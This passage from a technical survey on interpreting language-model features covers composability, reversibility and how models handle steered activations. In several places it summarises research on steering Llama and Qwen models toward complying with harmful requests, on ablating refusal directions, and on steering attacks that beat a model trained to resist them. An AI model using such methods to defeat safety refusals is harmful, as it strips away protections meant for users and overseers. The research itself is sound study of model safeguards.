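Changing only the country to Nigeria should give "Abuja", and changing only the relation to language should give "Chinese". "English" should appear only after both changes, much like the output of the network that needs both features. The effects could still be additive in the logits. For example, if the Nigeria group adds 1 to the logits of "Abuja" and "English", and the language group adds 1 to those of "Chinese" and "English", then "English" has a logit of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

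Two of the ablation results fit this explanation. Ablating the China group made other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw, the model's most likely answers to the question about the capital. Ablating the capital group made "China" and "Shanghai" more likely.

Deng and colleagues also tested translating English words and transforming verbs, for example into the past tense. The last column below is the product of the two separate success rates, which is the rate one would expect if the changes succeeded or failed independently.

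| Task | Country or word changed | Relation changed | Both changed | Product of separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The product is only a rough guide, because the rates are averages over cases of varying difficulty. Still, it suggests that the joint rate for verbs is low mostly because of poor effectiveness, since changing a verb's relation rarely worked even by itself. Combining the changes seemed to cause an additional loss only for translation. Some failures mixed old and new meanings. In one case, the prompt asked for the antonym of "break" and the target was the capitalised form of "include". The model wrote "Exclude", which is capitalised but is an antonym of "include", so the old relation still had an effect.

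The 90% joint rate for country facts is strong evidence that the groups combine in meaning. One reservation is that Deng and colleagues chose the country groups partly by checking whether ablation changed the answers in the expected way, and the steering test used a new question format but the same countries. The evidence is weaker for single features, since the joint rate fell to 75% when they changed only the most influential feature in each group. Published labels were little help in finding the groups. For prompts about Spain, no group contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

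### Products of features

Some compound meanings are hard to describe as a sum. "Starbucks" has to do with coffee and contains the word "star", but a text about coffee under the stars has both elements without being about the company. A standard SAE must either use a separate feature for "Starbucks" or represent both texts with the same two features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of features to the reconstruction:

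x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + a similar term for triples

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, aᵢ is its ordinary direction, and λ₂ is a learned weight. The direction bᵢⱼ contributes only if features i and j are both active. A dictionary of 16,384 features has too many pairs to learn a separate vector for each, so PolySAE builds the pair directions from a small shared set.

In GPT-2, the strength of a learned product hardly correlated with how often its two features occurred together (r = 0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlated strongly with co-occurrence (r = 0.82). The products therefore do not simply reflect co-occurrence, though arbitrary products would also show a low correlation. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger products for how well they matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. Clear examples included "star" with "coffee",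 and "genetic" with "mod" for genetically modified trees. But the products lowered the reconstruction error in only 3 of 12 configurations, which is weak evidence that activations contain such terms.

PolySAE's steering test does not answer this question, because it leaves out the products. Koromilas and colleagues added the ordinary directions aᵢ + aⱼ to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the compound became more likely. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than those of a standard SAE for 21 of 27 compounds, which suggests that training with products improves the ordinary directions. A test of the products would have to add bᵢⱼ and compare the result with the effect of aᵢ + aⱼ alone.

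### Combined steering vectors

Overlap is the simplest reason steering vectors might interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", so adding both at length 1 raises the projection onto each by only 0.55. For "casual" and "empathetic", the cosine is 0.46 and each projection rises by 1.46. If the vectors differ in length, the longer one dominates the sum.

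*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proposes removing such overlap before steering. The method converts the activation into coordinates in which the steering vectors are at right angles, changes each coordinate separately, and converts the result back. Its main example is the overlap between warmth and sycophancy. Whether to remove this overlap depends on its source. If the model has learned that warm people tend to flatter, some extra flattery is an expected consequence of steering towards warmth.

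Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that simply adding steering vectors can work if each is applied at a suitable layer and strength. They computed difference-of-means vectors in four Llama and Qwen models for output language, compliance with harmful requests (a "jailbreak") and conciseness. Language steering worked best at an early layer, and the other two at a middle layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4 and the others at layer 14 with a strength of 6.

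With these settings, the combination of language and jailbreak vectors scored higher on average than written instructions in all four models. The combination of language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower than instructions, and its results varied more between languages. Written instructions are a weak baseline for the jailbreak combination, because models often refuse when told to comply with a harmful request.

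Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors must be nearly at right angles to combine well. Most pairs of their vectors had cosines close to zero, but the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive overlap at late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the jailbreak vector weakened steering only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors overlapped most with it at late layers. However, Kang and colleagues added the vectors at early and middle layers, so the late-layer overlap was not between the vectors they used. A cosine near zero is also unremarkable, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

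A larger experiment indicates that right angles are not enough. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as "formal" or "funny", in nine models. They added the vectors at every layer and compared constant strengths with gates, which set the strength from the current activation:

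α = w·h + b

They trained w and b for each layer while keeping the steering directions fixed. Scores combine success on both attributes with relevance to the question, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, chosen separately | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| *ORBIT*, which rotates activations to avoid interference | 48.2 |
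| Written instructions | 72.4 |

The first three methods used the same directions, so the cosines between those directions cannot explain a 33-point difference. The strengths of the interventions, and how each strength depended on the others, mattered far more.

The 82.5 is an impressive result for control, but it is not evidence of composability in the sense of predicting a joint effect from separate ones. The joint training used texts that already had both attributes, so the gates could learn whatever combination of strengths produced such texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had the same sign at 71% of layers and tokens when trained separately, but at only 39% when trained jointly. Where the signs differ, one of the two vectors pushes away from its own attribute, which is hard to reconcile with labelling it as a push towards that attribute.

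Side effects may be even less additive than intended effects. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the accuracy of two Llama models on general knowledge and reasoning tests. Accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant-strength vector and 41.6% with two. If each vector had lowered accuracy by 8.4 points regardless of the other, accuracy with two would have been about 54%.

Strict requirements make the problem worse. Radevski and colleagues also tested constant-strength vectors for instructions that a program can check, such as "use 10 to 50 words". At most 1.6% of outputs met two such requirements at once, and the outputs were mostly broken text. Such vectors are often weak even for a single strict requirement, so combining them does not fully explain this result.

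### When a failure to add counts against a label

The labels "star" and "coffee" don't describe how a network uses the two features together. If the network writes "Starbucks" only when both are present, their effects aren't additive, even though both labels are correct. Additive effects would refute the hypothesis that the network needs both features. Researchers should therefore compare the joint effect with what the hypothesis predicts, on a scale chosen beforehand. For the questions about countries, the hypothesis predicts the answer "English", whether or not the probabilities are additive.

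A failure to compose is stronger evidence against the labels when they describe independent properties. A text can be both German and brief, so a vector for German should keep its effect when someone adds a vector for brevity. If it doesn't, one label may be wrong, but the vectors may also overlap, or the total change may be too large for the network to process normally. Researchers can test for overlap by correcting for it. To test whether the change is too large, they can lower both strengths or replace the brevity vector with a random direction of equal size. If the random direction suppresses German just as much, the failure is due to size. If only the brevity vector suppresses it, the two properties are related in the network, and the researchers have to revise either a label or the assumption of independence.

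If the effects of several interventions add up, that is only weak evidence that the features are labeled correctly, because Mueller, Lee and colleagues found features whose effects were additive but not selective. A correct answer to a new combination is much harder to explain without the labels. Ten country groups and three relation groups give 30 combinations, so a researcher could use some of them to choose the groups and intervention strengths, then predict the answers for the rest.

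## Reversibility of interventions

An intervention on activations does not change the weights, so rerunning the prompt without the intervention gives the original output, whatever the feature means. Recovering that output is therefore no evidence that the feature's label is correct, and neither is subtracting a vector immediately after adding it. An informative test either lets the network process the change before reversing it or applies an opposite change that should have its own visible effect.

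Three tests meet this requirement:

- The sign test: if adding a direction produces a behaviour, subtracting it should produce the opposite behaviour.
- The add-and-remove test: adding a direction should induce a behaviour where it would be absent, and ablating the direction should suppress the behaviour where it would be present.
- The round-trip test: after a change, one decodes the result and encodes it again, which should give back the intended value, or one makes the opposite change, which should give back the original.

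None of these is a test of the axiom of reversibility, which holds automatically in a network without feedback. They also presuppose that the edit is effective, since an edit that does nothing is easy to undo.

### Pushing in both directions

Let F(h) be a score for the behaviour. The effect of steering with strength α is the sum of two parts:

reversing part = [F(h + αv) − F(h − αv)] / 2

common part = [F(h + αv) + F(h − αv)] / 2 − F(h)

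The reversing part of an effect changes sign when α does, and the common part stays the same. The steering grids of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen include one feature for which the reversing part is larger and one for which the common part is larger. For the feature "humans creating art" at a strength of 500, the reversing part was 44 percentage points and the common part was 4. For the "self-disclaimer" feature, the reversing part was −19 points and the common part was −34. Most of the effect on disclaimers was therefore the same whether α was positive or negative, and the reversing part had the opposite sign to the one the label predicts.

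When the intervention strength α is small enough, adding and subtracting almost any direction will have nearly opposite effects, because a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short distance. Opposite effects from tiny steps are therefore no evidence for a label. The test supports a label only if the strengths are large enough to change the behaviour and the label predicts which sign has which effect.

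Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, ran such a test on epistemic abstention, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer. They computed the difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions in each of three datasets: questions about a text that lacks the answer, mathematical problems without a solution, and questions with a false premise. They then extracted the direction most common to the three vectors and oriented it towards the unanswerable questions.

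Adding this direction made three models abstain on answerable questions that they otherwise tried to answer. They abstained on 78% to 100% of such questions from the same datasets, and on 88% to 93% from a fourth. Subtracting the direction at the same strength greatly reduced abstention. The training questions had already fixed which way the direction pointed, so the result could have refuted the label. However, some of the outputs are abstentions only in a loose sense. When Lim and colleagues asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Gemma model replied that neither man had children. The direction may partly represent rejecting the question, with or without good reason.

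Difference-of-means vectors sometimes have the wrong sign. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), these vectors steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of four tasks. A researcher could flip the vector, but its label would then no longer predict the sign.

### Features without an opposite

Nothing follows from some labels about what subtraction should do. A text can be about the Golden Gate Bridge to a greater or lesser degree, but the least it can be is not about the bridge. Subtracting the bridge direction from a recipe for soup pushes the projection below its usual value for such texts, and there is no "negative bridge" for the model to write about. Three kinds of label lead to different expectations:

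| Label | Adding the direction | Subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Formal as opposed to informal" | More formal text | More informal text |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | Text about the bridge | No bridge where there would have been one, otherwise no prediction |
| "German" | German text | Another language if the text is German, otherwise no prediction |

A difference-of-means vector has an opposite by construction because it points from one group of texts to another, so its label should name both groups. For a vector computed from Chinese and English texts, "Chinese as opposed to English" is a better label than "Chinese", and it implies that subtracting the vector should favour English.

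The coordinates of a standard SAE cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this forces an SAE to split a two-sided concept such as male and female into two features or lose one side. Their SAE keeps the coordinates with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. One of its features was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. With two features, subtracting "male" is the same as adding "female" only if their directions are exactly opposite, so a failed sign test may be due to how the SAE split the concept.

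*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) attributes pairs of opposite features to the penalty on total activity in SAE training. Suppose sentiment is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single non-negative feature has to represent −1 as 0, so its values are 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1. Two opposite features can both be 0 when sentiment is 0, so their total activity is 1, 0 and 1. This averages only 2/3, so the penalty favours the pair. For a topic that is present in one text out of a hundred, a single feature has an average activity of 0.01, and a second one would have nothing to represent. Whether a concept gets one feature or two may therefore depend on how often it occurs rather than on how the language model uses it.

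It is unclear whether signed features fit real activations better. Zhu and colleagues report more accurate reconstruction in four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports less accurate reconstruction with the same method in a language model and a vision model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a different design in which a single feature has separate thresholds for positive and negative evidence. In any case, the add-and-remove test is more suitable than the sign test for labels that only mark whether something is present.

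### Adding and removing

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) required both tests in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, which examines how many directions it takes to control refusal. They distinguished refusal that results from safety training, such as declining a harmful request, from refusal in general contexts, such as declining a question about nuclear fission and fusion because the instructions tell the model to decline every request.

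They tested subspaces spanned by one to five directions. To add a behaviour, they added a weighted sum of the directions, and to ablate it, they removed the activation's projection onto the whole subspace. They counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, because gibberish after an ablation would otherwise have counted as not refusing. They call a behaviour t-dimensional for steering if control improves in both halves of the test up to t directions and hardly improves beyond that.

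Refusal from safety training passed the test with a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. As with the vectors of Braun and colleagues, different methods of computing that direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. General refusal failed even with five directions. In Llama, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three, but ablating them remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made the text less coherent.

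The label for the general refusal directions in Llama would have seemed correct if they had been tested only by adding them. The failed ablation suggests that adding them can make the model refuse, but that the model doesn't rely on them when an instruction tells it to refuse. The instruction is still in the prompt and may affect the output through other directions. Ablating the directions for safety refusal also had little effect on general refusal, so "refusal" is too broad a label for either set. Ablation and injection also disagreed about many token features in Pythia, so such conclusions need some care.

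### Round trips

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested visual features by decoding edited activations into an image and encoding that image again. They used the vision model DINOv3, which computes an activation for each patch of an image and collects information about the whole image in a separate summary token. They trained one SAE on the patch activations and another on the summary token. To raise a feature of the summary token, they changed patch activations just before the last layer, which then carried the change to the summary token. A decoder turned the changed patch activations into an image, and DINOv3 encoded this image. If the edit had added the feature's property to the image, the summary feature should be higher than after the same procedure without an edit.

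The experiment compared two edits of equal size. Dense steering follows the gradient, the direction in which the summary feature rises fastest. Sparse steering uses only directions from the patch SAE, chosen because they are active in the image and influence the summary feature. The sparse results below use 256 such directions. Edit size is relative to the length of all patch activations together. The last column gives the mean squared difference from the unedited reconstruction.

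| Size | Method | Change in feature before decoding | Change after re-encoding | Change in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dense | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 1% | Sparse | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.00004 |
| 3% | Dense | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 3% | Sparse | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.0003 |

Before decoding, dense steering seems far more effective than sparse steering. After decoding and re-encoding, only 16% of its effect remained at the lower strength, and at the higher strength the feature ended up below its starting value. Sparse steering retained 25% and 34% of its effect, respectively. Following a gradient raises the feature's value, but may do so through changes that an image cannot show. At the lower strength, dense steering still had the larger effect after re-encoding, but it changed the image more than a hundred times as much as sparse steering did.

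The decoder may cause part of the loss, since it may render unusual activations badly even if they have a clear meaning in the vision model. Gu and colleagues attribute the imperfect agreement to the limits of both the SAEs and the decoder. These limits matter most for individual patch features. When they scaled one such feature up or down and re-encoded the resulting image, the feature had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the summary features, which they steered through many patch features at once, the rate was 87.0%.

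In a language model, an intervention can be made at one layer and reversed at a later one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used steering vectors for four word tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation. They added a vector at its usual layer in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted the same vector at a later layer, leaving all other changes in place. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector before the late layers eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract it.

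Such a clean reversal also gives some reason to doubt a feature's label. If the intermediate layers had used the vector, they would have written their results into the residual stream along other directions, and subtracting the vector would not have removed those results. For example, once a model has used a past-tense direction to predict "was", subtracting that direction should not change the prediction back to "is". The results of Shih and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layers had not yet used the vector to compute anything that would remain after it was subtracted.

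### Why a reversal can fail

Scores with an upper or lower limit can make equal and opposite changes look unequal. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 4, and steering raises or lowers them by 2. Raising them increases the probability from 0.982 to 0.998, while lowering them reduces it to 0.881, a change more than six times as large. Likewise, a model that already answers every question cannot abstain any less. A sign test therefore needs inputs with room for change in both directions, or separate inputs for each direction.

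Thresholds can also make equal steps in opposite directions have unequal effects, even without a limited score. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) moved Llama activations step by step along the direction from English to Chinese and recorded the model's next token. The output stayed English up to a boundary and was Chinese beyond it. If an activation lies just short of such a boundary, a small step forward changes the language, but an equal step back does not.

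Full ablation erases the reading along the direction, but partial ablation does not. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use a version with an adjustable factor a:

h′ = h − a(h·v)v

Removing a fraction a of a feature's reading multiplies the reading by 1 − a. With a = 0.5, a reading of 6 becomes 3, and doubling it restores the 6. For any a below 1, dividing by 1 − a restores the reading but also enlarges any errors in it. At a = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the remaining reading grows to 1.

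Effects on generated text are the hardest to reverse, because each token becomes input for the next ones and a brief change can affect everything that follows. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response towards refusal. The model refused, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens fell into the region typical of refusals. Switching off an intervention restores the original behaviour only if the model also starts again from the original prompt.

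### Recovery without reversal

A network may also return to its earlier behaviour without an opposite intervention, because later layers can draw nearby activations together. Finlayson and colleagues call the regions where this happens basins, and the boundaries they found separate these basins. To map the basins, they moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and ran every point through several layers. Points near activations from real text ended up relatively close together. The layers usually stretched a zone between two real activations, which keeps the two apart.

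Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations that matched natural ones in simple statistics such as mean and variance. Natural activations generally grow slightly longer from layer to layer, but the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which later layers move unusual activations towards natural ones. The evidence is indirect, because an activation can grow at the normal rate and still be abnormal in other respects. Their steering experiment supports a causal role for the basins. On new web text, the best fixed steering strength left 8.2% of next tokens not Chinese, compared with 6.6% when they chose the strength that put each activation at the low point of the Chinese basin.

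Basins can affect the result of a round trip. Suppose that the later layers move every positive value to 1 and every negative value to −1, and that an activation starts at 0.4. Without an intervention, it ends at 1. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.1, which the layers move to −1. Adding 0.5 back then gives −0.5, which the next layers return to −1, so the equal and opposite change fails to undo the first. Subtracting only 0.3 would have left 0.1, which the layers would have moved to 1 anyway. A round trip with this smaller change would get a perfect score even without the return step.

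Language models sometimes correct their own output while an intervention is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. When the feature was about body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The second explanation was mostly correct but contained an out-of-place reference to Snell's law from optics.

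Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it excludes any silent return to the subject.

The model might detect the disturbance in its activations, or it might only react to the strange text it has written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered responses to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The text alone is therefore enough to prompt an attempt, and continued steering makes the attempt less likely to succeed.

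The text in the context explains less of what happens after the restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the model's writing was to the question while steering continued. The average was 8.7 without any helpful context, 30.4 after an ordinary passage on the right subject, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. Having on-topic text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal resistance to steering, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

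Fine-tuning can reverse the behavioural effect of a weight edit without undoing the edit itself. Glass and colleagues built steering edits into the weights of five models and then trained the models further on ordinary data. In the SOLAR model, an edit that shortened answers reduced their average length from 126.5 to 72.1 tokens, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 128.2. Undoing the edit would have restored the weights' former strength along the steering direction. Across all runs, however, only about 0.4% of that strength returned, so the models that regained their old behaviour did so through other changes to the weights.

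In all these cases, the behaviour returns while the change is still present or because later processing has absorbed it. Reversibility instead requires the opposite intervention to undo what the first one did. When a model recovers easily, interventions are less effective and can look more reversible than they are. A round-trip experiment therefore needs a control in which the researcher makes the change but omits the return step. If the original behaviour comes back anyway, the round trip provides no evidence about the feature.

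### What reversibility adds to effectiveness

A large disturbance may shorten a model's answers by chance, but it is less likely to shorten them when applied with one sign and lengthen them when applied with the other. So a successful sign test excludes some explanations that a test in one direction does not.

Side effects can reverse along with the intended effect, so opposite effects do not show that the label is complete. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined how steering towards traits such as sycophancy affected the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards. Some directions raised the rate and others lowered it, and steering the opposite way roughly reversed these changes. A sycophancy vector can therefore have opposite effects on sycophancy when its sign is flipped, and still affect safety in a way that its label omits.

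Comparing the whole result of a round trip with the original can also expose side effects that nobody thought to test for. Tests of selectivity such as RAVEL need a list of the attributes that should stay the same, and they miss damage to anything that isn't on the list. If "It is snowing" becomes "It was snowing" and then "It is raining", the comparison shows that the weather has changed. But the comparison misses any side effect that the return trip cancels. If the change to the past also makes the sentence formal, and the change back makes it informal again, the final sentence will match the original, and the fault will be visible only in the intermediate sentence.

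## Whether the model uses the changed activation as it uses its own

An intervention can produce the output the label predicts through a computation the model never performs on ordinary text. Suppose adding a "past tense" vector makes a model write "was". The later layers may use the changed activation as they use the activation from a real past-tense sentence. But the vector may instead be so large, or point in such an unusual direction, that it activates normally inactive units that happen to make "was" more likely. The intervention is effective in both cases, but only the first shows how the model handles tense.

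### A silent unit in a small network

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network in which this happens. Its activations have four entries, from which three units compute

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is positive, and class B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class B activation should change the network's choice from B to A.

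| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds both times, but on the first B it works only through u₃, which is 0 on every natural input. Replacing this steered activation with the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), sets all three units to 0, and the network chooses B again.

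Interchange interventions can also produce activations unlike the model's own. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although each coordinate has a natural value. Grant and colleagues call such departures divergence, and found it in language models after steering with mean differences, SAE reconstruction and distributed alignment search.

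Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part to zero. It is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terminology, if it activates a hidden pathway such as u₃. It can also be harmful if its effect appears only in contexts that nobody tested. In an extended version of the network, natural activations never lead to a third class, C, when the context input is below 1, but after the intervention any context input above 0.75 leads to C.

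Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The activity of u₃ is compatible with the claim that the vector can control the network's choice, but not with the claim that the network normally chooses this way.

### A hidden bit that the model computes with

It is easier to tell whether a model uses a changed value normally when the task's rules determine what should happen next. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on such a task. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes the state after each move. A state consists of a region, with four possible values, and a phase, with two. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order.

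The moves follow the multiplication rules of a group with eight elements. For the quaternion group, the states can be written as ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, where the letter gives the region and the sign gives the phase. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Order matters because i·j = k but j·i = −k. A second version of the task used the dihedral group, the symmetries of a square, which has a different rule for the phase.

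Shih and colleagues changed the model's internal phase at layer 12, on the token that states the current phase. They computed 16 directions from the differences between the mean activations for the two phases, and moved the activation along them from one mean to the other. The printed token stayed the same. For example, if the state is k and the next move is i, the correct next state is i·k = −j. A model that computes with the changed state, −k, should reach i·(−k) = j.

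The next phase agreed with the changed state in 80% of cases for the quaternion group and 91% for the dihedral group. Changes along the same number of random directions led to agreement in only about 2% of cases. Replacing the entire activation with the mean for the changed state worked no better than changing the 16 directions.

Agreement alone leaves two other explanations. The first is that the intervention merely pushes the model towards writing "plus". The move-swap control therefore keeps the changed state and replaces the next move. The second arises because the prompt lists all moves in advance, so the activation could already contain a prepared answer. The conflicting-continuation control takes the activation from another sequence that also reached −k, but in which the next move led to the opposite phase. In the worked case, the tests have these outcomes:

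| Test | Next move | Model computes with −k | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed phase | i | i·(−k) = j, plus | Change ignored: minus |
| Move swap | j | j·(−k) = −i, minus | Fixed push towards plus: plus |
| Activation from a sequence where j came next | i | i·(−k) = j, plus | Prepared answer copied: minus |

In the move-swap control, the phase implied by the actual move occurred more often than the phase implied by the other move, by 57 percentage points for the quaternion group and 68 for the dihedral group. In the conflicting-continuation control, the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, and the transplanted answer in the rest. Both controls also succeeded in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the changed state was 93% and 94%.

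When Shih and colleagues changed the phase, the original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned to give only the final state performed at chance. Only training on the intermediate states, used for a third model, made the model compute with the phase. A probe could still read the current phase perfectly in all three models, because the printed token shows it.

The changed phase also affected later steps. When the model wrote its own intermediate states, its final answer followed the change in 72% of cases for the quaternion group and 85% for the dihedral group, counting only runs without a mistake before the intervention. For the quaternion group, removing one attention connection at layer 22 eliminated 94% of the effect. But when the phase was not changed, the model still got the next phase right about 80% of the time without this connection. It probably has a second way to find the phase, so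 the changed activation may affect only one of the methods it normally uses.

This is strong evidence that a model can use a changed activation as a variable. But it comes from a task with known rules and from models trained to write the variable down, so for labels such as "refusal" or "past tense" it shows only that such use is possible.

### Function vectors at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads. To build one for translation, they gave a model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a word to translate. They also made a shuffled version in which the words were paired with the wrong translations. They selected the heads whose outputs did most to restore correct answers in the shuffled version, and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts.

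In the quaternion task, adding a function vector produced the intended next phase in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for changing the phase directly. But the median cosine between the two changes was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 phase directions. As with the vectors of Braun and colleagues, the two changes were similarly effective but had different directions, though later layers might convert one into the other.

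The main comparison used one ordinary task in each of two models. In Qwen2.5-7B the task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was to translate English into Spanish. Replacing a shuffled prompt with a correct one changed the activation at the final token by a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.80 and 20.22.

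The table gives each intervention's effect on the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative. A value of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the final token in the tested layer and every later layer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
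| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector for a different task, full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

So steering at this layer does not work by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces, because that activation has almost no effect by itself. In Llama, the steering effect was at least specific to the right vector. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked slightly better than the past-tense vector, which is evidence against the past-tense label whether or not the activation is natural.

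Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well there, and tested one layer in each. The transplant may have failed because the other tokens kept their activations from the shuffled prompt, which could have lacked information about the task. It may also have failed because the vectors came from attention heads in later layers than the one where they were added. If the model had not yet inferred the task at the earlier layer, its natural activation there would have little effect, even if later layers responded to the function vector in their usual way. A comparison at a layer where the natural activation works would be more informative.

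### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always leads to activations that no prompt can produce. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These natural activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost certainly not produce another.

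The proof covers random vectors and differences of means. It assumes smooth activation functions and weights that started from random values. One can design a vector that moves the activation to a natural point at one token, but the activations will almost certainly differ from natural ones again at the next token.

This theorem concerns exact equality, so it also applies to changes too small to matter. Changing an activation in its twentieth decimal place would normally stop it from matching any natural activation, but later layers would hardly respond. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish harmless from harmful divergence. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation, and their proof does not cover rounding in real computers.

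Their experiments on three small models do address how far steered activations are from natural ones. For each prompt, a search algorithm compared the activation at the first position with those of every token in the vocabulary, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations, but failed at the first token when activations were steered towards compliance with harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona. The nearest tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. The failure is partly due to the set-up, because every position was steered and the first has only as many natural activations as there are tokens.

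Another comparison used longer prompts, in which 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers preceded a harmful request. Llama-3.2-1B began to comply without steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were without the examples. Similar behaviour can thus arise from quite different activations.

For the same reason, a successful steering attack does not imply that a prompt could achieve the same result. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist internal attacks. It never complied when they made its response begin with "Here", but it complied in 91% of cases when they steered it. In the ordinary version, both attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

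### Sensitivity to different kinds of direction

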